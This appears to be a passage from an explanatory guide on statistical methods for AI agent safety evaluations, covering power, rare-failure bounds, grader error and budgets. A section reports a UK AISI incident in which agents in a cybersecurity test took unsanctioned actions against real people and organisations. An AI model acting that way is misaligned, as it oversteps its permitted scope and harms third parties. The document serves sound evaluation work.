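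| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Policy B | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| B − A | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so their mean has a standard error of 11.3/√12 ≈ 3.3 points. With the multiplier of 2.2 for 12 observations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17 points, so policy A is significantly safer. If the company ignored the pairing and combined the two policies' separate standard errors, it would get a standard error of 11.7 points and an interval from −14 to +34.

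A reader who has only the two published scores and standard errors can still do the paired calculation if the evaluator also reports the correlation between the two systems' scores:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

Miller therefore recommends publishing that correlation with the paired difference and its standard error. He illustrates why with two fictional models, one of which leads by 2.5 points on a maths test (paired standard error 0.7) and trails by 3.1 points (2.1) and 2.7 points (1.7) on two others. Only the lead in maths is statistically significant, but a reader who counted wins would choose the other model.

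### Power and the number of scenarios

Planning a comparison requires three choices. The significance level is the probability of declaring a difference when none exists, usually set at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. The minimum detectable difference, δ, is the smallest true difference that the design detects with that power.

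Miller's sample-size formula connects them. The company will call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is δ, the observed one varies around δ by chance, and it exceeds the threshold 80% of the time only if δ lies at least 0.84 standard errors above it. The smallest detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error of a paired difference follows from the variance formula given earlier for comparisons, in which σ_d² is the variance of the true difference from one scenario to another:

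δ = 2.80 × √( (σ_d² + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/R) / N )

Solving for the number of scenarios gives

N = 2.80² × (σ_d² + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/R) / δ²

In Miller's example, an evaluator wants to detect a 3-point difference and can measure each question's score without chance variation, so σ_d² is the only variance term left. With σ_d² = 1/9, the formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The value 1/9 is an arithmetic mistake. Miller assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives σ_d² = 1/12 and 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. His advice still holds, because correlations that low are plausible and most evaluations also have chance variation.

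Miller's second example has 198 questions, σ_d² = 1/9 and a variance of 1/6 within questions for each model. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even with unlimited answers, it would fall only to about 6.6 points.

With 12 conversations and 50 trials of each, the company can detect a difference of about 10 points, allowing for the small number of conversations. To detect a difference of 5 points under the same assumptions, it would need about 40 conversations.

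An underpowered comparison often misses real differences and exaggerates the ones it detects. In Miller's example with one answer per question, the standard error is 4.7 points, so only observed differences above about 9 points count as significant. If the true difference is 5 points, the evaluator will detect it about 18% of the time, and the reported difference will then be nearly twice the true one or more.

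### How many runs of a benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues used their 60,000 trials of coding agents to calculate how many times a team should run a whole benchmark. If the scores of repeated runs have standard deviation σ, the number of runs per agent for 80% power is

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)²

The factor of 2 is there because both agents' averages vary. The median standard deviation in their study was 1.5 points, and the lowest and highest were 0.7 and 1.8:

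| Improvement to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

On a benchmark with 500 tasks, 9 runs require 4,500 trials per agent and 36 runs require 18,000. Raising the power to detect a 2-point improvement from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs from 9 to 15. The formula assumes that the team already knows σ. A team that estimates σ from the same few runs needs slightly more runs, and σ can't be estimated from a single run.

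These numbers apply only to the fixed set of 500 tasks, because σ measures only how much scores vary when an agent repeats those tasks. Pairing by task would not help, since the chance variation in one agent's runs is unrelated to the other's. For a claim about programming tasks in general, the team also has to include σ_d², the variance of the true difference between the two agents from task to task. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 22 points, so that σ_d² is about 0.05. With 500 tasks, the choice of tasks alone contributes a standard error of 1 point, and the minimum detectable difference can't fall below 2.8 points. The team could therefore establish a 2-point lead on SWE-bench Verified with nine runs, but it could not establish that the lead extends to new tasks, however many times it repeated the same 500.

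### Many comparisons at once

A significance level of 5% applies to one test. If the company tests each of its 240 cells for an unusually high rate of unchecked refunds, and no cell is really unusual, it should expect 240 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms. Comparing its four policies in pairs takes six tests, and if all four are equally safe, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For the six comparisons between policies, the correction is manageable, since the company would need about 54% more conversations to keep the same power. It can avoid that increase by naming one main comparison, such as A against B, before it sees any results. For 240 cells, the corrected level is 0.05/240 ≈ 0.0002, and tests with ten trials per cell would detect few real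 problems at that level.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits false alarms to at most 5% of the flagged cells, on average. The company sorts the 240 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than 0.05 × k/240. It then flags the cells with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose the agent normally skips the check in 20% of trials, but in 40 of the 240 cells it does so in 70%. With ten trials per cell, the expected results are:

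| Method | Skips needed to flag a cell | Bad cells found, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 of 10 | 38 | 7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 6 of 10 | 34 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 8 of 10 | 15 | 0 |

Without a correction, there are 7 false alarms here instead of the 10 that a 5% level would suggest, because skips are counted in whole numbers and no cutoff gives exactly 5%. At the normal rate, the probability of five or more skips is 3.3%, and the probability of four or more is 12%.

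Partial pooling adjusts the estimates instead of the threshold. If all 240 cells had the same true rate, a hierarchical model would treat nearly all of the spread between their observed rates as chance and move the most extreme estimates most of the way back to the average. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide an isolated problem. If 239 cells had a rate of 5% and one had a rate of 90%, a simple version of the calculation would estimate the bad cell's rate at about 38% after 9 skips in 10 trials. A company looking for dangerous combinations should therefore also look at the raw counts.

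The most direct remedy is to retest the worst cells with fresh trials. In the example, the company could flag every cell with at least 5 skips in 10, which gives about 45 cells, and run each another 20 times, for 900 more trials. If it confirms only the cells with at least 9 skips in the new 20, it will keep nearly all of the 38 bad cells among them, and each of the 7 false alarms will have only a 1% chance of being confirmed. This finds more of the bad cells than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does.

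As with the worst wording, the company should estimate the rates of the confirmed cells from the new trials alone. If a cell with a true rate of 20% happened to show 6 skips in its first 10 trials, the 20 new trials would, on average, show a rate of 20%, but pooling all 30 would give about 33%.

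## Measuring rare behaviours

Suppose the company rewrites policy A's instructions, repeats the 600 trials and sees no unchecked refunds. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The company can rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

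p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a behaviour never appears in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is very close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 600 trials without the behaviour, the limit is 0.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level takes about 30,000 such trials.

An agent will pass such a test reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the threshold. At a true rate of 1 in 20,000, a run of 30,000 trials has a 78% chance of containing at least one failure. One failure raises the upper confidence limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

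Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes far more trials than showing that it is below some limit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million trials. Where a model made no errors in a million trials on their maths questions, they report an upper limit of 0.00053%, or 5.3/n. The multiplier is 5.3 rather than 3 because they use two-sided 99% intervals. However, the million trials reuse stored replies to about 100,000 questions, so they are not independent and the true limit is probably higher.

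### No failures on 12 scenarios

The company's 600 clean trials come from only 12 conversations. The 0.5% limit applies to the average rate over those 12 and holds even if their rates differ. A single conversation with 50 clean trials could still have a rate as high as 5.8%, and a single cell with ten clean trials could have a rate as high as 26%.

For customers in general, the formula with n = 12 gives a much higher limit of 22%. Suppose 20% of refund requests contain some detail, such as a forwarded receipt, that always makes the agent pay out without a check. Twelve conversations drawn at random will include no such request 7% of the time. When that happens, all 600 trials will be clean even though the agent pays one in five refund requests without a check.

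| Conversations | Trials of each | Upper limit for these conversations | Upper limit for all similar customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 12 | 500 | 0.05% | 22% |
| 120 | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which each conversation either always fails or never does. Repetition helps more when failures are intermittent. If the agent fails in 5% of trials on the dangerous requests, 50 trials of such a request have a 92% chance of revealing the problem. If twelve conversations with 50 trials each show no failures, up to 24% of requests could still be dangerous, but the overall failure rate could be at most 24% × 5% = 1.2%. The company can't rely on this lower figure unless it has reason to think that failures are intermittent. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among customers in general, it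 needs about 30,000 different conversations, and one trial of each is enough.

### Counting actions, runs or models

When failures do occur, the rate depends on what the evaluator counts. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The average of 0.16 actions per run (19/122) is useful for estimating the amount of cleanup needed. The chance that a run includes at least one such action is 8% (10/122), with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14%. This is lower than the average because one run can contain several related actions.

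The 8% pools seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If UK AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the pooled rate would probably have been higher without any change in the models. The last row doesn't show that each of the five models is safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs can't rule out a rate of 28%.

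Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, so one run may have contributed to failures in others. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. All the runs used one kind of task, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

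### Grader errors at low rates

A grader that is accurate enough to measure a failure rate of 30% can be too inaccurate to measure a rate of 0.1%. Suppose the company runs 100,000 trials, of which 100 are real failures. Its judge model flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and 1% of clean trials (its false-positive rate), so it flags 90 real failures and 999 clean trials. The measured failure rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the flags are wrong.

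If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the result. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the flagged share is ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate.

The correction works only if the company knows f very precisely. If it believed f was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would calculate a true rate of 0.21%, twice the real one. If it believed f was 1.1%, it would get a negative rate. Measuring f to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 clean trials with reliable human labels, and an error of 0.1 points is still as large as the true rate. Even if the company knew f exactly, chance would give the corrected rate a standard error of 0.12 points if it ran 10,000 trials instead of 100,000.

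At low rates, it is better for people to check every flag. Reading the 1,089 flagged transcripts would identify the 90 real failures, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 would give the correct total of 100. This removes the false positives, but the estimate still depends on knowing what share of failures the judge misses. The company can't easily find that out by reading unflagged transcripts, because only about 1 in 10,000 contains a failure. It could instead test the judge on known failures, though the judge may be worse at detecting new kinds. Sensitivity also matters when the judge flags nothing. If it is 90%, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n, and if the judge can't detect some type of failure at all, the test gives no limit for that type.

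Some graders have false-positive rates far below 1%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a model at OpenAI to grade replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For one kind, the grader flagged 1.7 replies in 100,000, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much higher than that. They used the same graders to predict rates before a model's release and to measure them afterwards, so the same mistakes could appear in both figures, and agreement between them doesn't show that the graders were right.

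### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

Evaluators can learn something about failures they have never seen by measuring how likely each input is to cause one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. An input with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look safe in a single trial, but many trials, or the model's token probabilities, can reveal the risk.

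The method is based on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of inputs. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one input in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that under certain conditions log n is approximately a linear function of −log(−log Q(n)) when n is large, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

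Suppose the company tests 1,000 customer messages. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 3/4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 for one message in 10,000 and about 1.7 for one in 100,000, which is an elicitation probability of 2%. The company would then expect its next 100,000 messages to include one with a probability that high, although the worst message so far elicits the behaviour only once in 1,000 attempts. The forecast depends heavily on a few messages. If the highest probability had been half as large, the forecast for one in 100,000 would have been 0.6%.

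Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. The method's forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the data. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

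The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test that counted any reply containing a keyword for the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though that was still about 17 percentage points. The method also did better than the simpler one on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking.

Extrapolation assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the pattern among the ten highest values continues. A separate cause of failure can break that pattern. For example, if one message in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a refund, a sample of 1,000 will probably include no such message. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many inputs as they had measured, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

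### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate to account for this. Suppose 1% of customers send a forwarded receipt, the agent fails in 5% of those conversations, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary trials would probably show no failures. The company instead uses half of its 1,000 trials for conversations with receipts and sees about 25 failures. Because it tested these conversations 50 times as often as they occur, it counts each failure as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is (25/50)/1,000 = 0.05%, which matches the true rate. It would take about 50,000 ordinary trials to see 25 failures.

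In general, if a case occurs with probability P in use and Q in the test, each failure receives the weight P/Q. The estimate is correct on average provided that Q is above zero for every case that can fail, but it can still be very unreliable if the test samples some of these cases too rarely. Suppose the agent also fails in 0.02% of conversations without receipts, which raises the true rate to about 0.07%. There is a 90% chance that none of the 500 trials without receipts will show this failure, and the estimate will then be about 0.05%. If one trial does show it, that failure has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.25%.

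Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on templates for school maths questions, in which the names and numbers can be changed. Their method runs a batch of questions, shifts the next batch towards the values that caused errors, and repeats this ten times. For one model and template, 82% of the errors occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. In the best case, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many questions to reach the same precision. Most gains were far smaller, and there was almost no gain where errors were common and spread out.

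The gain in the best case also depended on how the researchers defined an error. They ran the model several times on each question and took the majority answer. The gain was 156-fold with 16 replies per question, less than 3-fold with 8, and close to 1-fold (no gain) with 4. Majority voting removes random mistakes and leaves those that recur on particular questions, which are easier to target. A support agent that answers each customer once makes both kinds of mistake. The method also needs some failures to start from, because it can't learn from a batch without any.

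Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) followed up the work on extrapolation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applying importance sampling to the model's replies instead of its inputs. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from the altered model, and weighted each by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This estimates the elicitation probability of any harmful reply, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the probability of one fixed text. On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

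This version needs access to the model's weights, so the company couldn't use it on a hosted model. It also assumes that the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If the original fails in a way that the altered model almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and some of their estimates are below one in a billion.

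They also used the estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen requests, and the forecasts were close. But they had reworded each of 309 requests 25 times and then split the rewordings at random into a test set and an "unseen" set. Most unseen requests were therefore probably new wordings of requests in the test set, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts would be close for new topics.

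### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into more likely steps. It needs a score for how severe each result is. The evaluator runs a batch of inputs, selects the tenth with the most severe results, and uses the lowest score among them as a cut-off. The evaluator then makes small changes to the selected inputs and keeps only the changed versions that score at or above the cut-off. Severe results are more common in this new batch, and the evaluator repeats the process until many results reach the target severity. To estimate the probability of the failure, the evaluator multiplies the fractions selected at each cut-off (one tenth each) by the share of the final batch that reaches the target.

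*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models write extremely long outputs. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of outputs from 1,000 prompts had at least 492 tokens. The cut-offs for the longest tenth in the next two batches were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the fourth and last batch reached the target of 6,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300. The test took 3,700 calls, and ordinary sampling would be expected to find about one case in that many. The method needs only prompts and replies, so it works on hosted models.

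Splitting assumes that moderately severe results lead towards the worst ones. This is plausible for length, but an unchecked refund either happens or doesn't, so the company would have to invent a score for near misses. If the worst failures came from messages that otherwise looked safe, the first step would discard them. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases and found that the results agreed well, but they make no claim about its accuracy for rarer events, where ordinary sampling can't be used to check it.

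The estimated probabilities also don't describe real users, because the prompts were strings of 40 tokens that the software chose by mapping random numbers onto another language model's vocabulary. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of an output of at least 20,000 tokens was 55% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another.

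### The rate in use and the worst case

The company may want to know how many of next month's customers will get an unchecked refund, or whether a determined thief can get one. For the first question, it needs inputs that resemble real traffic. To predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and had the model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for a behaviour that turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the test setup didn't match the real product.

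Williams and colleagues also tried prompts that had caused failures in the past, which developers often use in safety tests. Among behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, these prompts predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation on the same kinds of behaviour.

A low failure rate in use doesn't protect the company against a thief. If one message in a million makes the agent skip the check half the time, the failure rate in use is 1 in 2 million, and even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss the failure. A thief who discovers that message needs about two attempts. A small change in wording can be enough to turn a request that almost never works into one that often does. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would comply less than once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time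 after an ordinary rewording.

An attacker whose attempts each have probability p of succeeding has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 3/p attempts, by the same calculation as the rule of three. If p is 1%, that is about 300 attempts. Extrapolation doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal, because their messages no longer come from the distribution that the evaluator measured.

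To study the worst case, the company has to search for it, for example by trying the most failure-prone combinations first. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. If the search finds a message with a 50% failure rate, the worst case is at least that bad. If it finds nothing, a different or longer search might still find failures.

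## Dividing a fixed budget between scenarios and repetitions

Agent evaluations can be expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one full run of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one of the related SWE-bench Multimodal costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model listed. At $500 per run, the 36 runs per agent needed to detect a 1-point improvement would cost $36,000 for two agents. Costs also depend heavily on the agent's configuration, and differed by a factor of 33 for identical tasks in a test reported in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*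 (2026).

Scenarios cost money too, which leaves less of the budget for trials. To add a conversation to its suite, the company has to pick a refund request from its records, remove the customer's details, build a matching order database and check that the grader works on it.

### The best number of repetitions

Suppose it costs c_s to make a scenario and c_t to run a trial. N scenarios with R trials each then cost

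B = N(c_s + R c_t)

For a fixed budget B, more repetitions mean fewer scenarios, because N = B/(c_s + R c_t). Putting this N into the earlier formula for the population variance, (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N, gives

Variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) × (c_s + R c_t) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on R: Rσ_b²c_t, which grows with R, and σ_w²c_s/R, which shrinks. Their product is the same for every R, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for R gives the best number of repetitions:

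R* = √( σ_w² c_s / (σ_b² c_t) )

Repetition is therefore most useful when scenarios are expensive compared with trials, and when results vary a lot between repetitions compared with the differences between scenarios. The ratio σ_w²/σ_b² was 0.34 for the median model in the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, who also derive this formula. It was 2 in Miller's example with evenly spread chances of success. The table gives the best whole number of repetitions for both ratios:

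| Cost of one scenario | Best R if σ_w²/σ_b² = 0.34 | Best R if σ_w²/σ_b² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 1 |
| Same as 1 trial | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Same as 10 trials | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Same as 100 trials | 6 | 14 |

By Zhou and colleagues' formula, a second run of each problem on their benchmark is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. They put the threshold at about 3.5 times, where R* passes 1, but the number of runs must be a whole number. Their design of five runs per problem would be the best choice if a problem cost 73 to 88 times as much as a run.

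An evaluator doesn't need to hit R* exactly. With a ratio of 2 and scenarios that cost as much as 10 trials, the 95% interval widens as follows when R is wrong:

| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra width | 25% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 7% | 25% | 72% |

Using half or twice the best number of trials per conversation is only 7% worse, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough. The company's plan of 50 trials per conversation for each policy is far outside the range where the number makes little difference.

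When several policies share the same scenarios, each added repetition means one more trial for every policy, so c_t in the formula becomes the total cost of those trials. For a comparison of two policies, σ_d² replaces σ_b², and the sum of the two policies' within-scenario variances replaces σ_w². Because σ_d² is often small, comparing two policies can justify many more repetitions per scenario than estimating one policy's rate.

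### The case for running each scenario once

If scenarios are free, the formula gives one trial per scenario as the best choice. With n trials in total and R trials per scenario, the variance is (Rσ_b² + σ_w²)/n, which rises with R. Compared with running five times as many scenarios once each, running each scenario five times makes the confidence interval twice as wide when σ_w²/σ_b² is 0.34 and 53% wider when it is 2.

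This argument applies only if the evaluator wants to know about a wider population of scenarios. If the evaluator wants to know only about the fixed suite, the company should run all 12 conversations and spend the rest of the money repeating them.

The argument also depends on an endless supply of good scenarios. An evaluator who has run all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can spend any remaining money only on repetitions or new wordings. A language model can write new scenarios cheaply, but somebody still has to check them for errors and near-copies.

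A third assumption is that the evaluator cares only about the average and not about consistency, which single trials can't measure.

Finally, running each scenario once makes sense only if the evaluator doesn't need separate estimates of σ_b² and σ_w². One trial per scenario isn't enough to estimate them separately, and without those estimates the evaluator can't calculate R* for the next evaluation.

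When these assumptions hold, the advantage of more scenarios also appears in practice. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested an agent that answers questions by making four web searches and reading five of the documents it finds. They compared planning all four searches in advance with planning each one after seeing the earlier results. They made this comparison in three ways, each using about 34 million tokens, and measured the standard error in points of F1, a score for how closely an answer's words match the correct ones:

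| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the design with five answers per search run and 12.6% lower than the design with three search runs. This supports adding questions, but it doesn't show that one search run per question is best, because none of the three designs used only one. The experiment also covers only one comparison and one family of models.

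The result is less clear in money than in tokens, because the 446-question design needed 5,435 search requests and the 174-question design only 2,128. When Ning and colleagues calculated costs from the recorded model fees and a range of search prices, they could not tell which design gave more precision per dollar. The company should therefore measure c_t as the full price of a trial, including searches, judge calls and discounts for reused input.

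### Pilots

The formula for R* requires estimates of both variances, which the evaluator can get by running some scenarios two or three times in a pilot. With two trials per scenario, the estimate of σ_w² is half the share of scenarios whose two results disagree. The estimate of σ_b² is the variance of the scenario averages minus σ_w²/2.

Suppose the company runs 40 conversations twice with policy A. The agent skips the identity check both times in 13 conversations, performs it both times in 13, and performs it only once in 14. Then σ_w² is 0.5 × 14/40 = 0.175. The variance of the 40 averages is 0.167, and subtracting σ_w²/2 = 0.0875 leaves about 0.079 for σ_b². The ratio σ_w²/σ_b² is 2.2, so R* is about 5 if a conversation costs as much as 10 trials.

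Zhou and colleagues tested such pilots by estimating the ratio σ_w²/σ_b² from two or three runs on half of their problems and comparing it with the ratio on the other half. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.27, which is large for a typical ratio of 0.34. Even with five runs on both halves, the average difference was 0.16, because the halves contained different problems. A poor estimate still leads to a reasonable design, because R* depends on the square root of the ratio and precision changes little near the optimum. For example, if a problem costs as much as 10 runs, a ratio of 0.1 gives an R* of 1 and a ratio of 0.6 gives 2.4.

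A pilot is less reliable for predicting the effect of using many more repetitions than the pilot itself included. Using two search runs on each of 48 questions, Ning and colleagues attributed 70% of the variance to differences between questions and 17% to differences between search runs. With five search runs on the same questions, the estimates were 32% and 55%. They recommend including more than two runs in a pilot meant to predict the effect of further runs.

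The pilot also gives an estimate of what a trial costs, based on a few tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that sampled costs may not reflect the cost of a full benchmark, since an agent may edit and test its code many times on one task and only once on another. The company should look at its most expensive pilot trials as well as the average, and keep some money in reserve.

The company can include pilot trials in its final results if it used them only to choose the number of conversations and repetitions. If it uses the pilot to drop conversations in which policy A did badly, the final rate will be too low.

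### Repeating only some of the tasks

An evaluator can repeat some scenarios more often than others. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) considered an evaluator who planned to run each of 880 programming tasks five times, for 4,400 runs in total, but has the budget for only 1,100. The evaluator wants to estimate the average score that all 4,400 runs would give.

The method runs every task once and 220 of them a second time. The evaluator picks those 220 at random before seeing any results. Because the first runs cover every task, differences in difficulty can't distort the score. The second runs show how often a task's result changes. If few of the 220 results change, repeating the other tasks probably wouldn't move the average much, and the interval can be narrow.

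Cheng and colleagues tested this method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for 16 model configurations. They compared it with drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, and repeated both methods 1,000 times per configuration. The method's 95% intervals were narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. It also reduced the squared error of the score by a median of 87%.

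The number of second runs matters:

| Tasks with a second run | Total runs | Median change in interval width | Configurations with narrower intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | +56% | 0 of 16 |
| 15 | 895 | −3% | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 968 | −19% | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 1,100 | −31% | 15 of 16 |
| 880 | 1,760 | −32% | 14 of 16 |

The score was accurate even when no task was run twice, but the interval had to be wider to allow for the possibility that unseen runs would give different results. A modest number of repetitions removed most of that extra width. Skipping some tasks to make room for more repetitions produced intervals about 30% wider than random sampling did.

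These intervals describe the planned 4,400 runs and don't show how a model would do on new problems. The method also depends on results that rarely change between runs. In the median configuration, 89% of tasks had the same result in all five runs, and the one configuration with wider intervals was an early DeepSeek reasoning model. When Cheng and colleagues applied the method to records of coding agents, counting up to two attempts as one run, their intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. One likely reason is that the agents' results varied more. Evaluators of agents should therefore not expect a 30% saving.

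### How much of a benchmark settles a comparison

Evaluators can also save money by stopping partway through a benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results of agents that had completed four benchmarks. He revealed the tasks a few at a time in many different orders and checked when the partial results supported the same conclusion about two agents as the full benchmark.

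A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if it met three conditions. Wrong conclusions had to occur in at most 5% of cases in each direction. At most 5% of cases could reach a conclusion before the tasks covered the benchmark's groups, such as its code repositories, roughly in proportion. And at most 25% of comparisons could remain unresolved. When the question was simply which agent scored higher, the smallest sufficient shares were:

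| Benchmark | What the agents do | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | operate everyday apps | 15% |
| tau-bench | serve customers | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repair software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | repair software | more than 95% |

The software benchmarks needed so many tasks because smaller subsets left too many comparisons unresolved, not because the conclusions were often wrong. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 94% of comparisons were unresolved. With 95% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved, just above the limit.

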